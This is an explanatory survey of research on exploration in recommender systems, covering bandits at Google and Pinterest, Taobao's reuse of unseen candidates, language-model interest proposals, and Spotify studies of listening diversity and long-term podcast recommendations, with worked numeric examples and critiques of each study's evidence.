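The number of satisfied daily users fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the discoverable corpus. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging the discoverable corpus would increase the number of satisfied users, but they caution that the relationship may be linear only over a certain range and that the benefit may level off once the corpus is large enough.

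How soon the benefit of a larger catalogue levels off depends on how rare excellent matches are. Shen and colleagues' model at Snap assumes that a viewer gets the best match among all available items. If match quality has a ceiling, adding items soon makes little difference. For example, if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 9 items averages 0.9, the best of 99 averages 0.99, and the best of 999 averages 0.999. If exceptional matches are rare but have no ceiling, each doubling of the catalogue can keep raising the quality of the best match by the same percentage. When fitted to the viewing time of Snap's new posts, this version of the model implies a gain of just under 5% per doubling.

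Shen and colleagues couldn't tell from their data which case applies. They also hid random parts of Snap's whole catalogue from individual viewers. Hiding 10% reduced viewing time by 1.2% (±0.7 percentage points), while hiding 5% had no clear effect. These small effects suggest that enlarging the catalogue by a similar amount would bring only a modest gain.

Hiding videos at random also differs from adding newly discovered ones. Hiding a random tenth of the catalogue removes some established hits and some videos by a user's favourite creators. Exploration adds videos that the system had overlooked, which the user might not have missed. Explored and ordinary videos have similar success rates, which weakens this objection but doesn't show that the two kinds are equally valuable to the same person.

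Pinterest's test comes closer to measuring the value of new content. Gudmundsson and colleagues showed one group of users nothing created after the test began, and removed an equal amount of content at random for everyone else, so both groups had catalogues of the same size. New content increased shopping sessions by 18.5%, several times its effect on other sessions. This is good evidence that people value new items, especially when they shop. The test doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because some of those items would have found an audience anyway, and by design it excludes any benefit of a larger catalogue.

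Su and colleagues have separate evidence that exploration enlarges the discoverable corpus and that shrinking the corpus hurts, but they report no test in which exploration made users more satisfied by enlarging it. The test by Wang and colleagues could in principle have shown such a benefit, but a month may have been too short, and the test measured time on the platform rather than satisfied daily users.

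Exploration also produces better training data, and the evidence for this benefit is more direct. Su and colleagues trained one model on data collected with exploration and another on data collected without it, much as YouTube had done in 2019, and ran both in a system that didn't explore. The model trained on exploratory data produced significantly higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months.

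### The neural linear bandit

Reserved places keep exploration separate from the main ranking, but Su and colleagues also built exploration into the ranker with a neural linear bandit. This method combines a neural network's predictions with the kind of uncertainty estimate that LinUCB used at Yahoo, and it works in four steps.

1. **Describe the pair.** The ranker is a neural network that predicts whether a user will finish a video. Its last layer turns the user and the video into a list of 128 numbers, φ. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability.
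2. **Record what is familiar.** For each training example, the system adds the matrix φφᵀ to a running total, Σ. Su and colleagues call Σ the covariance matrix, although it is the inverse of Σ that gives the uncertainty. The more examples have had similar features, the larger the corresponding entries of Σ.
3. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The variance of the score is σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. It is high when few past examples resembled this one.
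4. **Draw a score.** The system draws a random score from a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the network's own score. It then ranks the videos by the scores it drew, which makes this a form of Thompson sampling.

The calculation can be done by hand with two features instead of 128. Suppose the network has trained on 1,000 examples with features (1, 0) and 10 with features (0, 1). Each example of the first kind adds 1 to the top-left entry of Σ, and each of the second kind adds 1 to the bottom-right entry. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible, Σ then has 1,000 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table uses σ² = 10, as in the paper.

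| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Features φ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Network's score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of finishing | 60% | 50% |
| Variance of the score | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Range of most draws, as a chance of finishing | 55% to 65% | 12% to 88% |

A ranker without exploration would always put A first, but the bandit puts B first about 35% of the time. If the system gathers another 990 examples like B and the network's score for B stays at 0, B's standard deviation falls to 0.1, and B comes first about once in 400 times. A video with features (0.5, 0.5) would start in between, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

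Inverting the matrix after every example would be far too slow, so the system does it once per training run. To choose σ², the researchers trained five versions of the model, measured how much their predictions differed, and picked a value that made the bandit's uncertainty about as large as those differences.

The bandit's uncertainty about a video depends on how much data it has on videos with similar features, not on how often people have seen that particular video. In the example, a video uploaded a minute ago with features (1, 0) gets A's small uncertainty and hardly any exploration, although nobody has watched it. In practice, the features do partly reflect novelty. The bandit's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity, so newer and less popular videos tended to get more exploration. Its correlation with how active the user was came to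 only 0.02, so by this measure the system explores where it has little data on the video, regardless of how much it has on the user.

Pinterest compared a neural linear bandit with a simpler upper-confidence rule, whose bonus depends only on how often users have seen an item. The simpler rule does not use an item's features but can distinguish between new items. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that the neural linear bandit increased engagement with new content by a further 5.8%. They use the bandit in the final ranker but keep the simpler rule for an earlier stage because it is easier to run and understand.

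On Google's platform, the bandit enlarged the discoverable corpus much less than the reserved places had. With 5% of users and videos in each arm, the corpus grew by 5.3% at the threshold of 100 interactions and 5.7% at 1,000, compared with 119.4% and 58.5% for the reserved places. A likely reason is that the bandit only improves new videos' chances of outranking familiar ones, without guaranteeing them a place. Even then, a candidate generator must nominate them first.

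### More hits, and slightly more topics per person

Su and colleagues also tested the bandit for six weeks in an ordinary A/B test, with 0.3% of traffic in each arm. Positive feedback on fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent a video had to be to count as fresh. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and the average user responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

Su and colleagues suggest two immediate causes for these gains: the bandit helps people find new interests, and people who watch short videos like fresh ones. A larger discoverable corpus can't be the cause, because both groups shared the whole catalogue and a group that small could hardly change it. If they are right, exploration on this platform was less of a sacrifice than the usual account assumes.

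The results for the discoverable corpus are encouraging for aggregate breadth. With reserved places, the number of successful videos rose by about half at each threshold from 10,000 interactions up. When a distribution grows in proportion like this, the effective number of videos also rises by half, but the most popular 1% keep the same share of all interactions, so the hits remain as unequal as before. The figures also don't show whether the range of subjects widened, since the additional hits could all have been on one subject, such as dance.

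The only evidence about the breadth of individual users' interests is the 1.25% rise in the number of topics per user that drew a positive response, for example from 80 topics to 81. This small change may only reflect more viewing, since Su and colleagues don't report how much people watched in total or how they divided their viewing among topics.

### Matching new items to the right people

Later systems were designed to waste fewer trial views. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to Google's exploration system for short videos. It withholds a new video from a user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. If 40 of a video's first 100 viewers were satisfied, the cut-off is about 30%. A user with a 25% predicted chance of being satisfied won't see the video, even if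 every other new video would suit her less. The filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos the main system could recommend rose by 10%.

*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kwai, a short-video app owned by Kuaishou, looks for 200 suitable viewers for each uploaded video. The system considers only people who will probably open the app the next day, and it assigns each of them at most ten videos. Without such a limit, it had assigned more than 10,000 videos to some users and none to many others.

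In a test that split users and creators together, the first version increased the number of new videos reaching 10,000 showings by 8.4%. The system itself supplies only 200 viewers for each video, so the main recommender must have provided nearly all the other showings. After three weeks with the final version, 2.9% more creators were posting each day.

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook Reels used Thompson sampling for videos that had reached fewer than 10,000 people. A small additional network supplied the uncertainty estimates. New videos drew more traffic, and viewers liked and finished them more often.

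Pinterest offers the clearest evidence about aggregate breadth because it measured shares of engagement. Gudmundsson and colleagues call a content provider successful if its share of all engagement on the site exceeds a threshold. The number of successful providers rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. Growth in overall use can't explain this, since it would leave the shares unchanged. But the comparison had no control group, so other changes at Pinterest between the two years may have contributed.

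AI-made uploads could make item exploration harder, because people have limited time for trial views. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) model a platform that tests uploads on audiences of 100, then 500, then 2,500 people. When 5% of uploads are good, nearly all the videos that pass the last test are good. If uploads increase tenfold but the number of good ones stays the same, only about 12% of the videos that pass are good. The figures are illustrative, and videos in the model pass or fail on trial views alone. Google and Pinterest also use an item's content to predict its appeal, which should reduce the number of trials they need.

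### Taobao's unused candidates

The video feed on Taobao, a Chinese shopping service, has a ranker that scores hundreds of candidates per request and shows only a few. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves up to 200 of the highest-scoring unseen videos from each session for 30 days. It then offers the user those from categories the feed hasn't shown her in the past 15 days.

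In a live test, users encountered 3.5% more new categories, and a measure of the variety of content shown rose by 8.5%. Total views hardly changed, so heavier use doesn't explain these increases. Both measures describe what the feed showed, not what people chose to watch, but the number of videos watched to the end also rose by 2.6%.

This is closer to user exploration than to item exploration, because the categories are new to the user, at least for 15 days, but the videos needn't be new to the platform. It is also unusually safe, because the ranker already predicts that the user will like these videos. It gives little help to a new video if the ranker can't yet predict whether the user will like it.

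Fan and colleagues also tried inserting random videos from unfamiliar categories, including new ones. Users did not encounter significantly more new categories, and total views fell slightly, though not significantly. The ranker's errors help explain the failure. It predicted 4% more clicks than videos received in familiar categories, 15% more in unfamiliar ones, and 24% more in unfamiliar ones that the system boosted.

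The result is a good reason not to insert unfamiliar videos at random to broaden what each person watches. It is weaker evidence about the value of item exploration because the test divided only the users, so any good new videos that the random insertions uncovered would have become available to the control group too.

The gains from reusing candidates also went mostly to heavy users. The share of unfamiliar categories in what they saw rose by 8.9 percentage points, but it didn't change for the least active users because they open the feed too rarely to build up a stock of unseen candidates.

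## Language models that propose new interests

Exploration systems usually learn from their own platform's logs. They can offer chess to a football fan if other football fans have moved on to chess. But if the platform has hardly ever shown sea life to people who watch videos about buses, its logs contain almost no examples of that shift, and a model trained on them is unlikely to propose it. Google's discovery reward gives extra credit when a user takes to a new topic, but the recommender first has to find that topic by other means.

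A large language model has learned from text far beyond the platform, so it may connect subjects that the platform's logs don't. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, tested one on a short-video service with billions of users. The language model only proposes topics, in advance, and a conventional recommender then picks the videos. The language model couldn't pick them directly because it lacks information about the service's videos and its users' behavior. Running it at every visit would also be too expensive and too slow, since a recommender has about a tenth of a second to respond.

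### From two topics to a third

The system works in five steps.

1. An algorithm groups videos by their titles, hashtags, images and sound into 761 clusters with roughly equal traffic. A list of keywords describes each cluster.
2. The researchers fine-tune the language model, Gemini Pro, on logged cases in which someone who had watched two clusters took to a third.
3. The model reads the keywords of two clusters and writes those of a new one. It does this for all 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs, which takes a few hours, and the system stores the answers in a table.
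4. When a user opens the app, the system samples two videos from her past 30 days, favouring those she responded well to, and looks up their clusters in the table.
5. A conventional recommender, which predicts her next video from the sequence of earlier ones, chooses videos for her from the proposed cluster only.

In the paper's example, one cluster is about buses and trucks and the other is about tropical fruit. The answer is a third cluster about sharks, dolphins, penguins and diving. The paper labels this answer the way it labels training examples, so it was probably a change of interest already in the logs rather than one generated by the model.

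Using only two clusters keeps the table manageable, because three would require about 441 million entries. The drawback is that the model never receives the full range of a person's interests.

### Ten examples for every topic

The researchers started with about 250,000 logged cases. For each of the 761 clusters, they kept the ten pairs that most often led to it, which gave 7,610 training examples.

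If a tenth of the logged cases led to cat videos and only 25 cases led to beekeeping, a random sample of 7,610 would contain about 761 cat-video examples and, on average, fewer than one beekeeping example, while the balanced set has ten of each.

When the team trained on a random sample, the model proposed the same few clusters for a very large number of pairs. Training on balanced examples eliminated those dominant proposals and reduced the number of clusters that were rarely proposed. Without balancing, the model would have suggested topics already popular on the platform as most people's "new" interest, and would rarely have suggested smaller topics.

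It is less clear how much outside knowledge the model uses after fine-tuning. The model reproduced the logged third cluster much more often for its training examples than for new ones. Wang and colleagues take the low rate on new examples as a sign that the model relies on general knowledge instead of memorising the logs. But a gap between training and new examples is also the usual sign of memorising, and a 2025 follow-up paper found that the model had a 40% chance of repeating its training data.

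### What rose in the first live tests

This system drew a larger share of its recommendations from clusters the user had never interacted with than any production model in the comparison did, including a bandit that explored a tree of topics with a version of LinUCB. Users responded to its recommendations more favourably than to other exploratory ones, and about as favourably as to those from models that only exploit.

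Wang and colleagues measured the growth of interests with UCI@N, the number of users who watched videos from N different clusters in the past seven days. If 1,000 users reach 50 clusters under one system and 1,020 in an equally large group do so under another, UCI@50 is 2% higher under the second. The new system had a higher UCI@N than the bandit for values of N ranging from 20 to 200. It also increased total watch time and the number of users who watched for at least ten minutes. The paper plots these gains but does not state the percentages in the text, and it omits the dates of the trial.

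With only 761 clusters, moving from one to another is a bigger change than it was with the 10,000 clusters of the 2021 discovery reward. But a cluster counts once a person has watched a single video from it. Reaching 200 clusters takes at least 200 videos a week, so UCI@200 will tend to rise whenever people watch more, as they did here.

### Choosing among several proposals

When two clusters had little in common, the model often proposed a third with no logical connection to either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first tried training on more logged examples, which didn't improve novelty and risked strengthening the feedback loop. They then tried reinforcement learning from users' reactions, but after 5,000 steps the share of answers in the right format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The model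 had also learned that words such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a Korean pop group) earned high rewards, and it kept proposing them.

The version that worked uses a second language model as a judge, trained on users' reactions to the first model's earlier proposals, averaged over everyone with the same pair of clusters. The first model now generates five times as many proposals, and the second keeps those it predicts users will like most. Both models run before anyone opens the app, so they don't slow the service.

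In a live trial, for which the paper also gives no dates, people finished more of the recommended videos and responded positively more often. The number of distinct pairs of a user and a cluster they engaged with rose too, especially among active users, who supply more of the feedback. Recommendations were slightly less novel than with the first model alone, but still the most novel on the platform.

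Selecting the best of several proposals for each pair can make the selected proposals less varied across users. Suppose cats come up in 10% of the first model's answers for every pair, and the second model always prefers them. Cats would fill 41% of the table if the second model chose from five answers per pair, up from 10% with only one answer per pair. The effect may be much smaller in the live system, but Wang and colleagues don't report how the selected proposals were distributed.

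Meng, Ling and colleagues (2025) worked on keeping the table up to date in *Balancing Fine-tuning and RAG*. They found that, of the five clusters that most often followed a given pair, typically only one or two were still in the top five a month later. They continued to fine-tune the model monthly, but several times a week they also added the current most frequent next cluster to each prompt. In a live test that did not measure breadth, the platform's measure of satisfied user outcomes rose by 0.11% and its satisfaction rate by 0.25%.

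This update reintroduces some of the log data that the design was meant to avoid. But Meng and colleagues found that the model's answers often differed both from the hint and from what it had proposed without one.

### One video or a whole history

Two later Google systems gave the language model more input than two lists of keywords. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 four frames from a video the user had just engaged with. The model first reasoned about the content, then named a cluster to recommend next. To keep costs down, the system processed only the most popular videos, which accounted for 80% of views.

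The trial ran for over 30 days. More people spent at least ten minutes a day on the service, and the number of distinct user-video pairs with engagement rose. Neither metric is a good measure of the breadth of users' interests, since a user's tenth cooking video adds a new pair just as a first chess video does.

The paper's definition of serendipity is also narrower than the one used in the 2021 discovery reward. A recommendation counts as serendipitous if it belongs to a different cluster from the last video but to the same broader topic. A step from guitar lessons to piano lessons might qualify, but one from buses to sharks probably wouldn't. Training on such examples encourages small steps, although the researchers found that users were more satisfied with these recommendations than with videos from the same cluster.

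*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (June 2026) describes a system that suggests new interests without using the table. A small language model reads the titles of videos from a long stretch of a person's history, with similar videos grouped together. It writes a short description of each interest and suggests three related but new ones. For a viewer of sourdough videos, it might suggest cheese-making. The system starts this process in the background when the user visits and uses the results starting with the next visit. For each request, it picks one existing interest and one new one at random, and a conventional recommender finds matching videos.

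In a trial of over 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. The number of topics users engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. The last measure is unusual and valuable because most measures of exploration count a topic after a single good response.

The trial also shows how later stages can limit the reach of a good proposal. Videos from the new interests got 41% fewer impressions than those from existing interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The paper concludes that the new interests uncovered appealing topics that a traditional system misses. That may be partly true, but the ranker could also have raised the watch rate by letting through only the most promising unfamiliar videos.

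On YouTube Music, explaining a new suggestion mattered more than proposing it. In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini suggest artists that a listener had never played and give a written reason for each, based on the listener's tastes. The model sometimes invented plausible artists, so the system checks every name against a database. In a two-week test, engagement with the discovery shelf rose by 22% and its discovery metric by 8%.

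The researchers then removed the written reasons and the new artists separately. Engagement fell almost as much without the reasons as it did without the whole system, but it didn't change significantly without the new artists. The discovery metric fell somewhat in both cases, so proposing new artists did contribute to discovery. Most of the extra engagement, though, came from explaining suggestions better, including some that the older recommender had already found. These gains apply to one shelf, so some of them could have replaced listening elsewhere in the app.

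### Breadth against volume in the NEXT trial

*NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that suggests a follow-up to a video the user has just enjoyed. If the video is the first part of a story, the system looks for the second. If the video poses a riddle, a model that processes images and text writes a search query for the answer, then checks that the results follow from the first video. The system stores these pairs of videos in advance and inserts the second into the feed as soon as the user responds well to the first.

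In July 2026 the researchers reported a trial that ran for several weeks on a platform of about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. They interpret this as exposure to a broader set of videos. But the two increases are almost equal, so people saw about as many distinct videos per hour as before. Someone who used to see 200 videos a week would now see 201, and the extra one might well be the second part of a story they had already started rather than a video on a new subject.

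Two other trials of language models, Google's trial of interest summaries and one on the shopping service Taobao, allow a similar comparison. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes the Taobao trial, in which a language model inferred interests from long shopping histories and proposed types of product.

| Trial | Volume | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Google, interest summaries | Watch time +0.04% | Topics engaged with +0.04% |
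| Meta, NEXT | Watch time +0.53% | Distinct videos shown +0.51% |
| Taobao, RecGPT | Product pages viewed +9.47% | Variety of categories clicked +6.96% |

Breadth didn't clearly grow faster than volume in any of the trials, but that doesn't prove that tastes stayed the same. When tastes don't change, the number of topics normally grows more slowly than viewing, so the equal growth in Google's trial could indicate a slight broadening. The figures are too small and too heavily rounded to tell, though, and the 0.03% rise in active users could account for much of the increase in topics.

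YouTube's earlier trial of diversifying by creator, which used no language model, gave a clearer sign of broadening, since breadth there outgrew volume.

### The same new interest for everyone

Even if each person's interests widen, a shared language model may send many people to the same new topics. Suppose 100 viewers each watch a single topic, all different. The effective number of topics is 1 for each person and 100 for the group. If the model leads all of them to spend half their time on sea life, each person's number rises to 2, but the group's falls to 20. If it instead sent each viewer to a different neighbour's topic, the group's number would stay at 100.

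Google's 2024 design makes this possible because everyone with the same two clusters draws on the same table entry. Balanced training spreads the proposals across entries, but not necessarily across people. If a tenth of all viewers share one popular pair, that pair's entry determines what they are all offered. The judge added in 2025 could make the problem worse by favouring topics with wide appeal, as the failed attempt with "cat" and "BTS" did.

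Other parts of the design help vary recommendations between people. The system samples a new pair of clusters from a person's history at each request, so someone with 20 clusters can receive proposals from hundreds of entries. The conventional recommender also personalises the choice of videos, so two people who are both recommended sea life may see different videos. The 2026 summaries depend on a person's longer history, which should make identical proposals rarer, although different histories can still lead to the same popular suggestion.

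None of the Google or Meta trials tested the objection. They counted topics per user, videos per user, or user-topic pairs, all of which can rise while users converge on the same few subjects.

The best evidence for the objection comes from an offline test on the histories of 10,000 users of a streaming service. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) summarised what each person had watched in two ways, by averaging numerical descriptions of the programmes and by having a language model write a profile. With the written profiles, each person's list of ten recommendations was about 4% more varied than with the averages. But the lists of all users together covered about 80% less of the catalogue, and the recommended programmes were more popular.

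This is close to the predicted pattern, with slightly more variety for each person and far less across users. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that the profiles drift toward popular titles because language models learn from text that discusses those titles more often. The written profiles were more accurate only for the 18% of users who later watched nothing they had watched before. A service would most want to use the profiles for these users, but coverage fell by about three quarters for them too.

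The result may not fully apply to Google's systems. The streaming test matched profiles directly to programmes, while Google's recommender also uses viewing behaviour to choose videos within a topic. The test also measured recommendation lists rather than what people watched.

In Taobao's live trial, *RecGPT Technical Report* found that views shifted from the most popular products toward less popular ones, which suggests that users as a whole viewed a wider range of products. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, though shoppers looking for particular products may behave differently from people watching a feed. The report doesn't measure whether different users received more similar recommendations.

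A fair test would also need to compare language models with conventional recommenders, which can concentrate viewing too. In the simulations in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most conventional recommenders raised individual diversity but lowered collective diversity by up to 28%. A language model could therefore concentrate viewing, but less than the system it replaces.

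The necessary measures already exist. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures the overlap between two users' lists as the number of items in both divided by the number in either, averaged over all pairs of users. Two lists of ten with two items in common have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. Google already records which users engage with which clusters, so it could calculate the same overlap for topics, along with the effective number of topics for each trial group as a whole.

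## Spotify: personalised podcasts and long-term listening

In 2019, Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations on subscribers who were new to podcasts. The test measured both the breadth of each person's listening and the differences between people, while the Google and Meta trials of language models did not measure both. Spotify later trained its podcast recommender to optimise for listening over two months instead of a single play.

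### Choosing a first podcast

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries, which ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. None had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try", with ten shows, near the top of the app's home page. The control group got the ten shows most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose ten shows for each person based on their music history and demographic details.

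The experiment therefore compares personalised recommendations with popular ones rather than with no recommendations. It tests how personalisation affects people's first choices. It does not test a feedback loop, because neither list changed during the two weeks and the row disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast.

To measure individual breadth, the researchers calculated the entropy of each listener's streams over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. If a show had several categories, they divided each stream equally among them. The table gives the differences between the treatment and control groups, including for streams that began on the home page and elsewhere in the app.

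| Measure | All streams | From the home page | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | +36.33% | +59.17% | +12.55% |
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| Entropy, among those who streamed | −11.51% | −17.70% | −3.31% |
| Difference between listeners | +5.96% | +14.04% | No significant change |

Average entropy for streams from the home page was 0.654 in the control group and 0.538 in the treatment group, or about 1.9 and 1.7 effective categories.

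The last row compares each listener's category shares with the average listener's. Holtz and colleagues call this aggregate diversity, but it measures how much listeners differ from each other, not the variety of everything they heard taken together. That variety rose as well. The Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so the hits took a smaller share. (The reported levels of the difference between listeners look too high. With 13 categories, the published formula can't give more than about 0.52, yet the treatment group's figure is 0.753. The researchers may have used finer categories or another scale.)

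Personalisation made Spotify users more different from one another, whereas recommenders in most of the simulations described earlier made users more alike. This is probably because everyone in the control group of the same age group, gender and country saw the same ten shows. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which introducing a recommender left individual breadth unchanged or slightly higher and reduced aggregate breadth. They attribute the disagreement to differences in algorithms, settings and measures, but the choice of comparison group may matter just as much.

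### How much narrower?

The 11.5% fall in entropy covers only people who streamed something, and personalisation changed which people did. The newcomers it attracted might already have had narrower interests.

A revised version of *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* therefore estimates the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list. It uses age, gender and account age to estimate how likely each treatment-group listener is to belong to this group, and weights listeners accordingly. It finds a fall of 11.29%. The similarity to the raw figure is only limited reassurance, because these three characteristics explain less than 1% of the variation in how much people streamed. They can hardly separate committed podcast listeners from people who would stream a podcast only if shown a well-chosen list, so the estimate may still mix the two.

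Each person's score is also based on very little listening. People who listened only because of the personalised list streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average, so their entropy depends heavily on how many categories a show's creator assigned to it. A single stream of "World's Best Parents", which has four categories, gives an effective number of 4, while three different shows labelled only as true crime give 1. If popular shows tend to have more labels than niche ones, the control group would look broader for that reason alone. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from labels.

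Fewer streams per listener may also have contributed. The number of listeners rose more than the number of streams, so each listener streamed about 5% less on average, and shorter histories tend to have lower entropy.

When the researchers included everyone in the experiment and gave non-listeners an entropy of zero, average entropy rose by 21.16%, mostly because more people listened to podcasts. The experiment measured only podcasts, so a music listener who adds a history podcast may have a podcast entropy of zero even though she has broadened what she hears.

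The experiment is therefore good evidence that personalisation spread listeners over a wider range of shows, but weaker evidence that it narrowed individuals' interests.

### After the recommendations stopped

Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until 17 July 2019. The effects on streaming, on the breadth of each user's listening and on differences between users all shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. The researchers conclude that people returned to the listening habits they would otherwise have had, and that a company can correct unwanted effects of personalisation.

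That conclusion is strongest for the first few weeks. In late May Spotify gave the personalised row to all users, so from then on both groups received the same kind of recommendations and would have grown more alike in any case. The row also moved to a less prominent position.

The rapid fading makes it less likely that the test changed people's tastes. The rise in streams from other parts of the app is weak evidence of such a change, because it would include episodes that people played from their libraries after finding the show on the home page. Holtz and colleagues do suggest, however, that personalisation may have affected what people sought out for themselves.

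### Measuring breadth by the distance between songs

Holtz and colleagues warn that a company could lose subscribers if their listening becomes narrower. They base this warning on *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which studied about 70 billion music streams by more than 100 million people in July 2019.

Entropy treats two Beatles songs as no more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant. To account for similarity, Anderson and colleagues used a model trained on 850 million playlists, which represents each song as a vector of 40 numbers. Songs that often appear near each other in playlists get similar vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the songs a person played, weighted by the number of plays. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each song's vector and that average, which is 1 when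 the two point in the same direction. The listener's score is the weighted average of these similarities, so a high score means narrow listening.

The calculation is easy to follow with two numbers per song instead of 40. Suppose a listener divides her time equally between songs at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Her average position is (0.9, 0.3) and her score is 0.95. If the second song were at (0, 1) instead, her score would be 0.71, which is much broader. The entropy of her plays would be the same in both cases. In practice the two approaches mostly agree, with a correlation of −0.77 between this score and entropy over genres. (It is negative because a high score means narrow listening and a high entropy means broad listening.)

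The researchers scored the breadth of each subscriber's self-chosen and "programmed" listening separately. Self-chosen listening, which came from searches, personal collections and other users' playlists, was broader for the vast majority. In a separate comparison over the year from July 2018 to July 2019, people whose listening broadened also shifted away from programmed sources and toward their own libraries and playlists.

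This doesn't show that the algorithm narrowed anyone's taste. People may put on a programmed playlist when they want an hour of similar music and search when they want something else. The programmed category also included charts and playlists chosen by Spotify's editors, so it didn't measure personalised recommendation alone.

### Why broad listeners stay

Anderson and colleagues found that subscribers who listened to a broader range of music were much more likely to stay with Spotify. They grouped subscribers by how many songs they had played in July 2018 and checked who had left a year later. Among the least active subscribers, the rate of leaving was 30 percentage points above the service's average for the narrowest listeners and 5 points above it for the broadest. Among highly active subscribers, it was 3 points above average for the narrowest listeners and 7 points below for the broadest.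 Broad listeners on the free service were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the broadest listeners were 35 percentage points more likely than the narrowest to subscribe within a year.

But something else, such as a love of music, could lead people both to listen broadly and to stay. Suppose half of all subscribers are enthusiasts, of whom 80% listen broadly and 10% leave within a year. The other half are casual listeners, of whom 20% listen broadly and 40% leave. Suppose also that within each group, broad and narrow listeners are equally likely to leave. Overall, 16% of broad listeners would still leave, compared with 34% of narrow ones.

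Comparing people who play the same number of songs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two people who play equally many songs can still differ in how much they care about music. An account shared by a household would also show broad listening and be harder to cancel.

Such explanations are more plausible because breadth is stable over time. The correlation between people's breadth scores was 0.72 in neighbouring months and 0.56 after a year. The comparison is therefore largely between different kinds of people, not between broader and narrower periods in the same person's listening. Anderson and colleagues note that the link may not be causal. To test whether it is, a service would have to give randomly chosen users broader recommendations and see whether fewer of them left.

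The paper's one randomised experiment compared ways of ordering songs in Spotify playlists such as "All Out 80s" for 540,000 users of the free service over a week. Ordering songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised streams by 25.66% among narrow listeners, but only by 10.03% among broad ones. A company that judges recommendations by streams will therefore see its biggest gains from matching narrow listeners' existing tastes.

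### Two months of credit for one recommendation

Spotify's home page had used exploration since at least 2018. McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), in *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, presented Bart, an epsilon-greedy bandit for choosing recommendations together with the explanations that label each row of the page. Spotify's patent *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits* describes how the system predicts satisfaction for each combination of item, explanation and context, and retrains on its own logs. It measures satisfaction by immediate signals such as clicks. (The newer bandit that divides the page between music and podcasts also has an immediate reward.)

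An immediate reward treats a show that people try once and drop as equal to one that they follow for months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that distinguishes the two. For shows that a listener has never tried, it ranks each one by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the days during roughly the next two months on which she plays the show again. The paper calls a show's expected number of return days its stickiness.

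For example, two shows might compare as follows if the app recommends each of them to 1,000 people.

| | Show A | Show B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a first listen | 10% | 7% |
| Expected return days | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| First listens | 100 | 70 |
| Total listening days | 360 | 392 |
| Score | 0.36 | 0.392 |

A recommender trained on first listens would choose show A. The long-term recommender chooses show B, although 30 fewer people try it. The return days in the example are realistic, since in a sample of 400 new Spotify podcasts, a quarter averaged 2.6 days or fewer and a quarter averaged 4.6 or more.

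The recommender personalises both parts of the score. An existing model predicts the chance of a first listen. To predict return days, the researchers gave each show a second list of numbers, which the system combines with the numbers that describe a listener's tastes. They fitted this second list to the behaviour of people who had discovered the show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier. The system can therefore learn that fans of true crime tend to return to a show but fans of comedy do not.

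The score is a special case of a more general formula, which credits a recommendation only with the difference it makes:

(chance of listening if recommended − chance if not) × (1 + future days after a listen − future days without one)

Both subtracted terms are close to zero for an unfamiliar show. Spotify checked this by selecting shows to recommend to some users but not displaying the recommendations. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show as users who saw the recommendation.

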